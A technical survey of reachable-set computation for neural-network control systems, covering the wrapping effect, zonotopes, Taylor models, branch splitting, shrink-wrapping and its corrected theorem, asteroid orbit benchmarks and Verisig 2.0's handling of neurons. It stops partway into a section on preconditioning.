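# Reachable-set computation for neural-network control systems: shrink-wrapping, branch merging and over-approximation error

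## Reachable sets, over-approximation and branches

A neural-network control system consists of a physical system (the plant) and a neural network that computes the plant's control inputs, usually at fixed time steps. The plant might be a car, a drone or an aircraft, and the control input a steering angle or a thrust. Engineers obtain the network by training, so no design document describes what it will do in a given state, and tests cover only the starting states that somebody tried. Reachability analysis covers a whole region of starting states at once by computing, step after step, sets that contain every state the system can reach from that region. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, no start in the region leads to one.

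Over many steps, the computed sets grow larger than the true ones and split into branches, each of which the tool must follow separately. A set that is too large tends to split more often, and merging branches usually makes the sets larger.

### The closed loop

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verisig 2.0*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, set out the loop in its usual form. At each sampling time a sensor takes a measurement y of the plant's state x. The network turns y into a control input u, and the plant holds u constant until the next sampling time while its state moves on according to the laws of motion. Then the cycle starts again. At the sampling times alone, the whole system is a repeated map:

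yₜ = g(xₜ),  uₜ = h(yₜ),  xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

where g stands for the sensor, h for the network and f for the plant.

A common small example is Mountain Car, a benchmark from reinforcement learning in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use these equations for its position p and velocity v:

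pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ
vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.0015uₜ − 0.0025 cos(3pₜ)

The thrust u lies between −1 and 1, so the engine changes the velocity by at most 0.0015 per step, whereas the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the right-hand hill, so the car must first back up the left one to gain speed. In this study, a small network (two hidden layers of 16 neurons) sets the thrust, and a second network estimates the position from a camera image. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.55 and −0.45.

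The reachable set at step t, written Xₜ, is the set of all states the system can be in at that step, starting from any state in the initial set X₀. Xₜ₊₁ is the set of states f(x, h(g(x))) for all x in Xₜ. If the sensor is noisy, Xₜ₊₁ contains the successors for every possible value of the noise. For Mountain Car, Waite and colleagues follow the sets for 90 steps. A safety property holds if no Xₜ overlaps the set of bad states. A goal property requires the reachable set to end up entirely inside the set of goal states. In the version of Mountain Car that Ivanov and colleagues use, this means every state in the set has to end up at position 0.45 or beyond.

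### Why tools over-approximate

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every neural-network control system, whether it ever reaches a given target set. They construct a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. The network has three inputs and three outputs, which hold the current line of the program and the two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The plant only feeds the output back as the next input. The system reaches the target set exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for every system would also solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable.

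This theorem concerns runs of unlimited length, whereas verification tools usually analyze a fixed number of steps. A network with ReLU neurons (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so with a suitably simple plant, a tool could in principle compute exact sets for 90 steps. The obstacle is the number of polyhedra, since every neuron may be active for some states and inactive for others. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for a single pass through such a network, with no loop, and the known exact methods for such problems can take exponential time. This approach does not work for Mountain Car, because its controller has smooth sigmoid and tanh neurons and its plant contains a cosine. Its reachable sets can therefore have curved edges,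 which no finite union of polyhedra can describe exactly.

Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set Rₜ of some convenient shape that provably contains Xₜ. The over-approximation error is the amount by which Rₜ exceeds Xₜ. A method is sound if its computed sets never miss a reachable state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that takes a box of states and returns another box containing every possible successor. If R₀ contains X₀, and each Rₜ₊₁ contains all successors of Rₜ, then Rₜ contains Xₜ at every step, however large the over-approximation error is.

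If a sound computation finds no bad outcome, then none can occur in the model from any state in the initial set, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. This proof depends on the model's assumptions. In the Mountain Car study, for example, the bound on the camera network's error is statistical and holds with 95% confidence, so the reachable sets hold with the same confidence.

When Rₜ does meet the bad states, the system is not necessarily unsafe, because the overlap may contain a truly reachable state or consist entirely of over-approximation error. The correct answer is then "unknown" rather than "unsafe", so the verifier that Li and colleagues describe can return verified, falsified or unknown. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an actual run that reaches a bad state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026)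 classes the search for such a run as falsification, a weaker kind of check, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

Ivanov and colleagues ran four tools on a set of benchmarks, including an adaptive cruise controller. Verisig 2.0 took 529 seconds to prove that the controller had the required property, while its predecessor Verisig and NNV returned "Unknown". Since the controller does have the property, those two tools failed because their reachable sets were too large. On one of the small benchmarks, all four tools returned "Unknown", so the comparison doesn't show whether that controller works.

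### The wrapping effect

Each computed set is the starting point for the next, so over-approximation error that is minor after one step grows over later steps.

When an axis-aligned square is turned 45 degrees about its centre, its size stays the same, but the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it has sides √2 times as long. If a tool treats this box as the set, turns it another 45 degrees and boxes it again, the sides grow by another factor of √2. After ten steps, the box's sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times their original length and its area is 1,024 times the original, although the true set has not grown.

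This growth of error is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs when a tool encloses a set in a simple shape again at every step. The rotating square is a classical example due to Ramon Moore, and a frictionless oscillator traces out the same kind of rotation in position and velocity. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) gives the general growth factor for a turn by an angle θ as |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Over one full revolution in eight equal turns, a square of width 0.1 grows to a width of 1.6. By the same formula, smaller steps make the growth worse. Sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees enlarge the square about 72-fold, and as the steps shrink, the factor for a full revolution approaches e^(2π), or roughly 535.

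The computed range can grow rapidly even when the true system settles down. In *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, Revol (2022) works through a digital filter in which each output is 1.8 times the previous output, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus a nearly constant input. Ordinary simulation settles near 14, with the true deviations shrinking by about 5% per step. In interval arithmetic, the width of the computed range grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step, reaching 117 at step 10 and about 323,000 at step 20. This happens because successive outputs are closely related, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of their variation, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and adds their widths.

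### Intervals, zonotopes and Taylor models

How fast the error accumulates depends on the shape a tool uses to store its sets. The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval per variable. Boxes need only two numbers per variable and are very fast to compute with, but they don't capture how the variables depend on one another, and losing this information causes the error in both examples above.

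A zonotope records some of it. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_q, called generators, and consists of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q in which each β lies between −1 and 1. For example, a square of side 0.1 around the origin has the generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses zonotopes to pass sets through networks, gives two rules. Applying a linear map to the centre and each generator gives the exact image of the zonotope. The tightest box around a zonotope extends from the centre along each axis by the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries for that axis. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square's generators are about (0.035, 0.035) and (−0.035, 0.035), and the tightest box is 0.141 wide. The tool can report this box, but it continues computing with the generators, so after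 eight turns the box is 0.1 wide again.

Zhang and Yap used Moore's example of a rotating square to measure the benefit of tracking orientation. They covered the square with small boxes to within a tolerance of 0.02. When the computation tracked the square's orientation, 85 boxes were enough at each of the nine times they checked, but the number needed kept rising when it re-boxed the set at every step.

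Zonotopes gain generators as the analysis proceeds. *RAZeR* (2026) describes the usual cycle for a nonlinear system: at each step, the tool replaces the dynamics with a linear map, applies that map, and then enlarges the result to account for the linearization error. The enlargement is a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. For zonotopes, this means joining the two lists of generators. In two dimensions, an error box contributes two generators per step, so a square would have 182 generators after 90 steps. Tools shorten the list from time to time by order reduction, which adds some over-approximation. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) points out that the convex hull of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so merging two branches into one zonotope usually adds error as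 well.

Boxes and zonotopes are also convex, but true reachable sets often are not. Suppose that x stays fixed while y grows at the rate x², and that the system starts on the line from x = −1 to x = 1 with y = 0. After one unit of time, the states form the arc y = x². Any convex set that contains both ends of the arc must also contain the point (0, 1) halfway between them. Zhang and Yap calculate that this point is about 0.618 from the arc, measuring distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences. More accurate arithmetic cannot remove this error. Covering the arc with small boxes instead took 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

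A Taylor model can follow the curve. Ivanov and colleagues define a Taylor model of a function f over a domain D as a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder. The value and derivatives of p, up to its degree, match those of f at the centre of D, and f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. In reachability analysis, f typically maps a starting state to the state some steps later, so p approximates the later state as a function of the starting state. The arc above is given exactly by the polynomials s and s², for s between −1 and 1, so its remainder is zero.

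Taylor models add and multiply as follows, where Int(p) is an interval that contains all values of p over D:

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)
(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂, Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂)

A small example shows both the strength and the weakness of these rules. Let s run from −1 to 1, and take the models 2 + s and 1 − s, each with the remainder [−0.1, 0.1]. Their sum is the constant 3 with remainder [−0.2, 0.2], that is, the range from 2.8 to 3.2. Plain intervals would give everything from 0.8 to 5.2, because they cannot cancel the s. For the product, the polynomial part is (2 + s)(1 − s) = 2 − s − s². The remainder needs the ranges of the two factors, which are [1, 3] and [0, 2]:

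[1, 3]·[−0.1, 0.1] + [0, 2]·[−0.1, 0.1] + [−0.1, 0.1]·[−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.3] + [−0.2, 0.2] + [−0.01, 0.01] = [−0.51, 0.51]

One multiplication has made the remainder five times as wide. If the tool bounds 2 − s − s² term by term, it gets [0, 3] instead of the true range, [0, 2.25], and multiplying the result by the second model again widens the remainder to about [−1.37, 1.37]. The remainder is then about two thirds as wide as the range of its polynomial.

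The growth comes from the terms with Int(p), in which the tool puts a box around a polynomial and uses the box to scale the old error. This reintroduces wrapping. It happens often with neural networks, because a second-order approximation of a single sigmoid neuron squares the neuron's input model and adds a new interval for the approximation error, in every layer at every time step. Ivanov and colleagues note that once the remainder makes up a significant part of the set, Taylor model arithmetic degrades into ordinary interval analysis. Shrink-wrapping is used in this situation to replace a Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder.

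### Guards, resets and branches

So far, each step has turned one set into one set. Many systems, however, follow different rules in different circumstances. The standard model for them is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, each with its own equations of motion. A guard is a condition on the state that permits a switch from one mode to another, and a reset changes the value of some variable during the switch. A thermostat, for example, has one mode for "heater on", one for "heater off", and guards on the temperature.

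In the Mountain Car study, the cases arise because the network that estimates the car's position from camera images makes larger errors in some parts of the valley than in others. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the positions into up to seven regions, each with its own error bound. A guard tests whether the car is in a given region, and the matching reset widens the measurement by that region's bound.

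A single car position satisfies exactly one guard, but a reachable set may straddle the boundary between two. Suppose the computed positions run from −0.52 to −0.48, with a boundary at −0.50, and the measurement error is at most 0.01 on the left and 0.05 on the right. Because the error bounds differ, the states on each side lead to different ranges of thrust and different sets at the next step. Leaving out either group would miss reachable states and make the method unsound. The tool therefore continues with two sets, called branches, and must propagate each separately from then on.

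Each branch can split again at every step, so if a set can meet up to k cases per step, there are up to k^T branches after T steps. With seven regions and 90 steps, this maximum is about 10⁷⁶. Real computations stay far below it because a set of moderate size meets only one or two regions at a time, and often only one. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, repeated the Mountain Car experiment with a limit of 300 branches per step and never reached it.

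The authors report that the number of branches grew exponentially in the later part of a run with a model racing car. The car's controller steers 15 degrees one way or the other depending on the sign of an error term, so a set splits whenever its range of errors contains zero. This is about the worst kind of rule for a reachability tool, because the error is close to zero most of the time when the car is following its course well. Over 50 steps, there could be up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, branches.

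Over-approximation error feeds this process, because an inflated set can cross guards that the true set never touches. One result from the Mountain Car study fits this explanation. With the valley cut into five equal regions, the largest computed set was 0.520 wide and the average computation took 19,824 seconds. With six equal regions the figures were 0.251 and 9,059 seconds. More regions would ordinarily mean more splitting, but here the smaller sets went with less than half the computing time. (The boundaries also lie in different places in the two cases, so set size may not be the only reason.)

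Any method for handling branches must therefore be judged on both the size of the sets it computes and the time it takes. Studies measure size differently, for instance as the largest width at any step or the total area over all steps, and computing times depend on the machine. Verisig 2.0 took 529 seconds to complete the cruise-control proof on 40 cores and 1,512 seconds on one. Comparisons are thus safest within a single study. For the racing car, Geng and colleagues varied the maximum number of branches, enclosing similar branches in a common set whenever there were too many. With at most 25 branches, the computation took 49 hours and the sets covered 3.89 square metres in total. Raising the limit to 100 increased the time to 109 hours and reduced the area to 2.61 square metres, while a limit of 500 took 336 hours and reduced it only to 2.45. The lowest limit also weakened the safety result,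 as the tool could prove only that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the wall, compared with 21 centimetres for limits of 100 or more.

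## Shrink-wrapping in verified orbit calculation

Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, physicists at Michigan State University, devised shrink-wrapping for verified integration, the computation of guaranteed bounds on the solutions of a differential equation. They applied it to the orbit of 1997 XF11, an asteroid that passes close to Earth. Astronomers know the asteroid's position and velocity only to within a measurement error, so the calculation starts from a small box of possible states and must enclose every orbit that begins there, over several years. The system has no controller or guards, so the set never splits into branches and over-approximation error is the only problem.

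Taylor models do not solve this problem by themselves, because wrapping still affects their remainders. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002), an independent review of the method, gives the example of a linear map from (y₁, y₂) to (6.2y₁ − 3.8y₂, 6.3y₁ − 3.7y₂). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so in the long run the true deviations at most double at each step, but the remainder grows tenfold because interval arithmetic adds 6.2 to 3.8 and 6.3 to 3.7. Over ten steps, doubling amounts to a factor of about 1,000 and tenfold growth to a factor of ten billion.

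### Absorbing the remainder

Shrink-wrapping takes place after a time step, when the tool holds a polynomial and a remainder for every state variable. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, give the formula for how far the polynomials must grow to cover the remainders. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, break the procedure into four steps and work through a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1, and take the set

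2 + 4x₁ + ½x₁² + [−0.2, 0.2]
1 + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ + [−0.1, 0.1]

The tool first shifts the set to the origin by removing the constants 2 and 1. It then multiplies by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. Here this just means dividing the first line by 4 and the second by 3:

x₁ + ⅛x₁² + [−0.05, 0.05]
x₂ + ⅓x₁x₂ + [−0.034, 0.034]

Each line now consists of the variable itself, a nonlinear part and a remainder. In the third step, the tool computes three bounds:

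- d, the largest absolute value in any remainder, here 0.05;
- s, the largest absolute value of any nonlinear part, here 1/3;
- t, the largest absolute value of any partial derivative of a nonlinear part, also 1/3.

For a system with v variables, the shrink wrap factor is

q = 1 + d / ((1 − (v − 1)t)(1 − s))

The formula requires both s and vt to be less than 1. In the example, q = 1 + 0.05/(⅔ · ⅔) = 1.1125. Finally, the tool multiplies every non-constant term of the original polynomials by q, puts the constants back and drops the remainders:

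2 + 4.45x₁ + 0.556x₁²
1 + 3.34x₂ + 1.11x₁x₂

In this example, the new set contains the old one, with some excess around the edges. As Neumaier points out, the first use of shrink-wrapping also breaks the link between the current set and the initial conditions. A pair (x₁, x₂) no longer represents a particular starting state, which rules out some applications, such as finding the starting state that leads to a required end state.

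For the asteroid, the enlargement is far smaller than in the example. Makino and Berz give typical values of d = 10⁻⁷ and s = t = 10⁻⁴, which make q about 1 + 10⁻⁷. With six state variables (three for position and three for velocity), the denominator is 0.9994, so the nonlinear terms increase the enlargement by less than a tenth of a percent. If every step needed the same factor, a thousand steps would enlarge the set by 0.01%. While s and t depend on how nonlinear the problem is, d comes mainly from the limited precision of the arithmetic. Makino and Berz estimated that quadruple precision and smaller time steps could bring d below 10⁻¹².

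### How a larger set can lead to a smaller one

The shrink-wrapped set is never smaller than the set it replaces, so any benefit has to come in later steps. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, illustrates this with a single multiplication. Let x run from −1 to 1, and take two identical Taylor models, x + [−δ, δ]. With δ = 0.1, each covers the range from −1.1 to 1.1. By the usual rules for Taylor models, their product is

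x² + [−0.21, 0.21]

and its range is [−0.21, 1.21].

If the tool shrink-wraps the two models first, each becomes 1.1x, which covers the same range from −1.1 to 1.1. The product is then 1.21x², and its range, [0, 1.21], has the same upper end as before but no negative values.

These values came from the cross terms, in which x multiplies an error. The rules bound these terms separately from x², so the lower bound of −0.21 combines the value of x² at x = 0 with cross terms that are largest when x is 1 or −1. Even if the errors in the two factors were independent, the product could not fall below −0.01. After shrink-wrapping, the error is part of the polynomial, so the multiplication preserves the error's relationship to x.

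In this one-variable example, shrink-wrapping does not enlarge the set. With several variables it usually does, so it helps only if the later reduction in over-approximation outweighs the enlargement. Bünger writes that only numerical evidence supported the method's sometimes very large benefits, and that a complete error analysis was still missing from the literature. His own paper addresses the more basic question of whether the enlarged set always contains the original, and does not supply that analysis.

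### The flaw in the original theorem

Let B be the box in which every variable runs from −1 to 1, and let M be the polynomial part after the shift and the normalisation of the linear terms. According to Makino and Berz's theorem, the set qM(B), which is M(B) with every point multiplied by q, contains M(B) together with the remainder. Bünger disproved this with the following two-variable example:

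M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99), with d = 0.0052

The nonlinear part is at most 0.99 in absolute value and its derivatives are at most 0.48, so s = 0.99 and t = 0.48 meet the theorem's conditions. The shrink wrap factor is q = 1 + 0.0052/(0.52 · 0.01) = 2.

M sends the corner (1, 1) to the point (1, 0.25). For 2M(B) to contain this point, some (x₁, x₂) in B would have to satisfy 2x₁ = 1 and 2(x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99) = 0.25. The only solution is (0.5, 1.055), which is outside B. The doubled set therefore does not contain all of M(B), even without the remainder.

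The original proof starts from a box around the origin with half-width 1 − s, which lies inside M(B). Multiplying by q moves the sides of this box outwards by (1 − s)(q − 1). Makino and Berz concluded that the border of M(B) must move outwards at least as far in every direction. This is true of boxes centred on the origin but not of sets with curved edges. Multiplication moves each point along its line from the origin, so a low part of a curved edge can end up where a higher part used to be. In the example, where the first coordinate is 1, the top edge of the set drops from 0.25 to 0.14.

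A defender of the theorem could object that the practical procedure would have removed the constant −0.99 beforehand. Bünger therefore gives a second example, in which the nonlinear part has no constant or linear terms at all:

M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + α(x₁² − x₂²))

The theorem fails here for every α between 0 and ¼ and every d up to 1/20. For example, with α = 0.1 and d = 0.005, q is about 1.0069. Without the remainder, the corner (1, 1) stays where it is, but the remainder can move it to (0.995, 1.005). That point is outside the scaled set, which extends only up to about 1.0046 where the first coordinate is 0.995.

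For small values, the gap in this example is roughly α times d. With α = 10⁻⁴ and d = 10⁻⁷, close to the typical values for the asteroid, it would be about 10⁻¹¹ in the normalised coordinates. A gap this small would hardly matter in an ordinary orbit calculation, and the counterexamples do not show that any published enclosure missed an orbit. But a method that can miss even a small part of the set is not sound. Since α and d can be arbitrarily small, requiring smaller values of s, t and d would not make the theorem true.

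Neumaier complained in 2002 that the public descriptions of shrink-wrapping were not detailed enough for others to check the asteroid results, although he noted that lectures that year had provided much of the missing information.

### Stretching the domain instead

Bünger's correction applies the factor q to the variables instead of the output. It replaces p(x) with p(qx), which evaluates the same polynomial over a slightly larger box. This makes no difference for linear terms, but a quadratic term gains a factor of q² instead of q.

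The simplest version is Lemma 1 of his paper. Write the normalised function as f(x) = x + g(x), and let qB be the box in which each variable runs from −q to q. Suppose that no partial derivative of g exceeds t in absolute value anywhere in qB, that t is less than 1/v, and that

q = 1 + d / (1 − vt)

Then f(qB) contains every point of f(B) with every error of up to d in each coordinate.

For the proof, take any point a in B and any error e with components of at most d in absolute value. The task is to find a point x in qB for which f(x) = f(a) + e. Since f(x) = x + g(x), this is the same as

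x = f(a) − g(x) + e

Call the right-hand side h(x), and consider the box with half-width q − 1 around a, which lies inside qB. For any x in this small box,

h(x) − a = g(a) − g(x) + e

By the mean value theorem, each component of g(a) − g(x) is at most vt(q − 1) in absolute value. Adding the error gives at most vt(q − 1) + d, which equals q − 1 by the definition of q. The function h therefore maps the small box into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a box into itself has at least one fixed point. This point satisfies x = h(x), so it is the point required.

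With the typical asteroid values and six variables, the old and new formulas both give an enlargement of about 1.0006 × 10⁻⁷, so in such a case the correction adds practically nothing to the size of the set.

For sets with stronger curvature, a single bound t for all derivatives is too crude. In the example from Neher and colleagues, Lemma 1 yields no valid factor, because stretching the domain also increases the derivatives, and no q satisfies both conditions at once. Bünger's Lemma 2 gives each variable its own factor, qᵢ = 1 + dᵢ + sᵢ, where dᵢ bounds that variable's remainder and sᵢ is now an allowance for the nonlinear part. The allowance has to satisfy

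|∂gᵢ/∂x₁|(q₁ − 1) + … + |∂gᵢ/∂x_v|(q_v − 1) ≤ sᵢ

throughout the stretched box. For the same example, this gives factors of about 1.068 and 1.090, both below the 1.1125 of the original formula.

The allowances appear on both sides of this condition because they also determine how far the box stretches. Bünger's algorithm therefore estimates them in up to three rounds, increases the result slightly and then checks that the condition holds. If any factor exceeds 1.01 during the estimate, the algorithm skips shrink-wrapping for that step. This limit is a rule of thumb and would exclude the example above.

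### Thin sets and blunting

Shrink-wrapping can also fail because of the normalisation, which multiplies the remainder by the inverse of the linear part. If the motion has squeezed the set into a sliver, the columns of the linear part point in nearly the same direction and the inverse has large entries. For example, if the columns are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.01), the inverse can enlarge a remainder 100-fold, and shrink-wrapping then has to absorb the result.

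Neher and colleagues show that the older parallelepiped method has the same weakness. It encloses each set in a parallelotope (a parallelogram, or its equivalent in more dimensions) whose sides follow the motion of the system. In a linear system whose eigenvalues differ in size, the sides turn towards the fastest-growing direction until the parallelotope is too thin to use. They expect shrink-wrapping to break down eventually for such systems. Neumaier likewise thought it unlikely to work well where a system preserves volume but is locally unstable, since such a system stretches sets in one direction and squeezes them in another. He conjectured, but did not prove, that it would work well for systems that are stable everywhere along the path.

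Makino and Berz proposed a remedy called blunting. They sort the columns by length, construct perpendicular unit vectors from them in that order, and add to each column a multiple of the matching unit vector. This pulls each column away from the ones before it. With a multiple of 0.3, the two columns above become (1.3, 0) and (0.9, 0.31), and the inverse enlarges a remainder only about threefold. However, a parallelogram with the new directions must have almost twice the area of the old one to contain it.

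How well this works depends on the system and on the multiple, or blunting factor. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, compared blunting with the QR method, which uses perpendicular axes throughout. Blunting behaves like QR when the factor is large and more like the parallelepiped method when it is small. In one test with five variables and five different eigenvalues, errors grew more with blunting than with QR at every step, and small factors gave the worst results. In another test, where four of the five eigenvalues were equal, blunting again did worse at first but did better than QR after about 40 steps, and small factors worked best. They found neither method clearly better and concluded that the factor of 0.001 suggested by Makino and Berz is not always a good choice. They were unable to extend their analysis to nonlinear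 systems.

A set can also be too strongly curved for shrink-wrapping. In that case, Bünger suggests enclosing the whole set, including its curved part, in a parallelotope. For the example from Neher and colleagues, this would require factors of 1.175 and 1.367, compared with 1.068 and 1.090 for shrink-wrapping. The set would also lose its curved shape. This fallback uses the same inverse matrix as shrink-wrapping, so it does not help with very thin sets. If neither method works, the algorithm can continue with the Taylor model and its remainder unchanged.

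### Results for the asteroid

Bünger tested his version in a program called verifyode and compared it with results Ingo Eble published in 2007 for three other programs. AWA, by Rudolf Lohner, uses interval methods without Taylor models. COSY-VI, by Berz's group, and Eble's own RIOT both use Taylor models with the original form of shrink-wrapping. The test computed the orbit of 1997 XF11 around the Sun, ignoring the planets, from a starting box 10⁻⁷ wide in each position coordinate and 10⁻⁶ wide in each velocity coordinate. The table gives the width of the computed range for the first position coordinate.

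| Program | Width after 2.75 years | Time (s) | Width after 5.5 years | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| COSY-VI, shrink-wrapping only | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,454 | no result | – |
| COSY-VI, with QR preconditioning and blunting | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,703 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,427 |
| RIOT | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,336 | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 111,640 |
| verifyode | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,401 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,467 |

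Part of each width is real spread, because asteroids that start at slightly different speeds drift apart. After 2.75 years, four of the five results are close together, and AWA computed its result in three seconds. RIOT had the narrowest range at 2.75 years, but its range grew more than 200-fold in the second half of the run. By 5.5 years it was 71 times as wide as verifyode's, which had less than tripled. AWA's range was about seven times as wide as verifyode's.

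The computing times are only roughly comparable. Eble ran his three programs on a 1.83 GHz AMD Sempron, and Bünger used a 3.6 GHz Intel Xeon, but COSY-VI is compiled Fortran code, while verifyode runs in MATLAB, which is usually slower. Still, the difference in hardware is far too small to explain why AWA needed five seconds and the Taylor-model programs needed an hour or more. Bünger attributes much of this gap to high-order Taylor model arithmetic, whose benefits do not yet justify the extra computation over such short periods.

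The programs also differ in how many years of the orbit they can compute. AWA broke down after 7.44 years and verifyode after about 7.64. COSY-VI with shrink-wrapping alone completed 2.75 years but not 5.5. With QR preconditioning (a change to perpendicular coordinates) and blunting added, it reached 23 years without difficulty. Both COSY-VI runs used shrink-wrapping, so the extra years came from preconditioning and blunting. Bünger draws the same conclusion about preconditioning, which verifyode did not yet have. The results from RIOT and COSY-VI lack a strict guarantee, since both programs relied on a theorem that his counterexamples show to be faulty.

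An earlier comparison favoured Taylor models more strongly. Neumaier reports that Makino tuned both COSY-VI and AWA for the asteroid problem and found that COSY-VI produced about 1,000 times less over-approximation per revolution but took about 60 times as long to run. AWA completed about three revolutions.

The advantage of Taylor models is easier to see when the starting set is large. Bünger's second test uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which model cycles in predator and prey numbers. The starting box is 0.1 wide in both variables, a million times as wide as the asteroid's position box. All the Taylor-model programs completed a cycle, but AWA could not. The final range of the first variable was 0.424 wide for COSY-VI with shrink-wrapping alone and 0.468 wide for verifyode. Adding blunting but no preconditioning widened COSY-VI's range to 0.737 and increased its computing time from 23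 to 43 seconds, so blunting can make results worse when a system does not need it.

### Later work

Berz and Makino later applied Taylor models to another asteroid, Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029. *NEO Encounter 2029* (Bernelli-Zazzera, Lavagna and colleagues, 2009), a study for the European Space Agency (ESA) that Berz and Makino co-wrote, reports that the long journey around the Sun was easy to enclose. The encounter was much harder to enclose because Earth's gravity makes the motion strongly nonlinear. The team had to rewrite the equations to limit the growth of the remainder and let the program split the box into smaller ones automatically.

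Other work has improved the tools for computing with Taylor models. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) describes how to implement several kinds of preconditioning, with and without blunting. ESA's *Accelerated Taylor models for verified integration* (2025) reports a faster form of Taylor-model arithmetic. In preliminary tests, it handled polynomials in three variables 8 to 155 times as fast as an open-source alternative.

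A complete error analysis of shrink-wrapping for nonlinear systems still appears to be missing. Zhang and Yap, in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*, guarantee a limit on over-approximation differently, by covering the final set with small boxes to within a chosen tolerance. For a Lotka–Volterra system with a starting box 0.2 wide, followed for two units of time, the fastest version needed 1,024 boxes and about seven seconds to meet a tolerance of 0.01. They suggest combining the method with Taylor models in future work.

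## Shrink-wrapping for neural-network controllers in Verisig 2.0

In the asteroid calculation, the remainder came mainly from the limited precision of the arithmetic. A neural-network controller is a much larger source of error, because the tool must replace every neuron with a polynomial at every time step. Verisig 2.0, developed at the University of Pennsylvania, limits this error with two techniques that originated with Makino and Berz. It uses preconditioning inside the network and shrink-wraps the plant's state when the remainder becomes too large.

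### From one neuron to a whole network

Each neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a smooth S-shaped function to the result. The function is either the sigmoid σ, with outputs between 0 and 1, or tanh, with outputs between −1 and 1. Ivanov and colleagues carry out these operations on Taylor models in three steps: a linear map, a Taylor expansion and a composition.

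Suppose a neuron computes σ(2y₁ + y₂ + 1), and its inputs have the Taylor models

y₁ = 0.15s₁ + [−0.03, 0.03]
y₂ = 0.1s₂ + [−0.04, 0.04]

with s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1. The linear map gives the weighted sum

x = 1 + 0.3s₁ + 0.1s₂ + [−0.1, 0.1]

which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The tool expands the sigmoid around the midpoint of this range:

σ(x) ≈ 0.731 + 0.197(x − 1) − 0.045(x − 1)²

By Taylor's theorem, the error of this approximation is at most 0.002 anywhere in the range. For the composition, the tool substitutes the model of x into the expansion. With u = 0.3s₁ + 0.1s₂, the polynomial part becomes 0.731 + 0.197u − 0.045u². The new remainder has three parts:

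- the linear term contributes 0.197 · 0.1, or about 0.020;
- the squared term contributes 0.045 · (2 · 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.1²), or about 0.004, where 0.4 is the largest value of u;
- the approximation of the sigmoid contributes 0.002.

The total is about ±0.026. The remainder was a quarter as wide as the polynomial's range before the sigmoid and is about a third as wide after it.

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the tool repeats these steps until it has a Taylor model of the control input as a function of the starting state. It then passes this model to the plant. The small Mountain Car controller has 33 neurons, so 90 time steps require almost 3,000 such approximations for a single branch.

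Other tools treat the network as a unit. ReachNN*, for example, evaluates the network at many sample points and fits a polynomial to the results. This works well for systems with a few variables, but higher-dimensional systems need too many samples. Verisig 2.0 avoids sampling by going through the network neuron by neuron, and it can process the neurons in a layer on separate cores because they do not depend on each other. The method requires differentiable neurons, so Verisig 2.0 does not handle ReLU networks.

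### Preconditioning

The squared term in the example multiplies the remainder by interval bounds on a polynomial. When a layer has several inputs that depend on one another, these bounds form a box around a tilted set, and the box can be far larger than the set.

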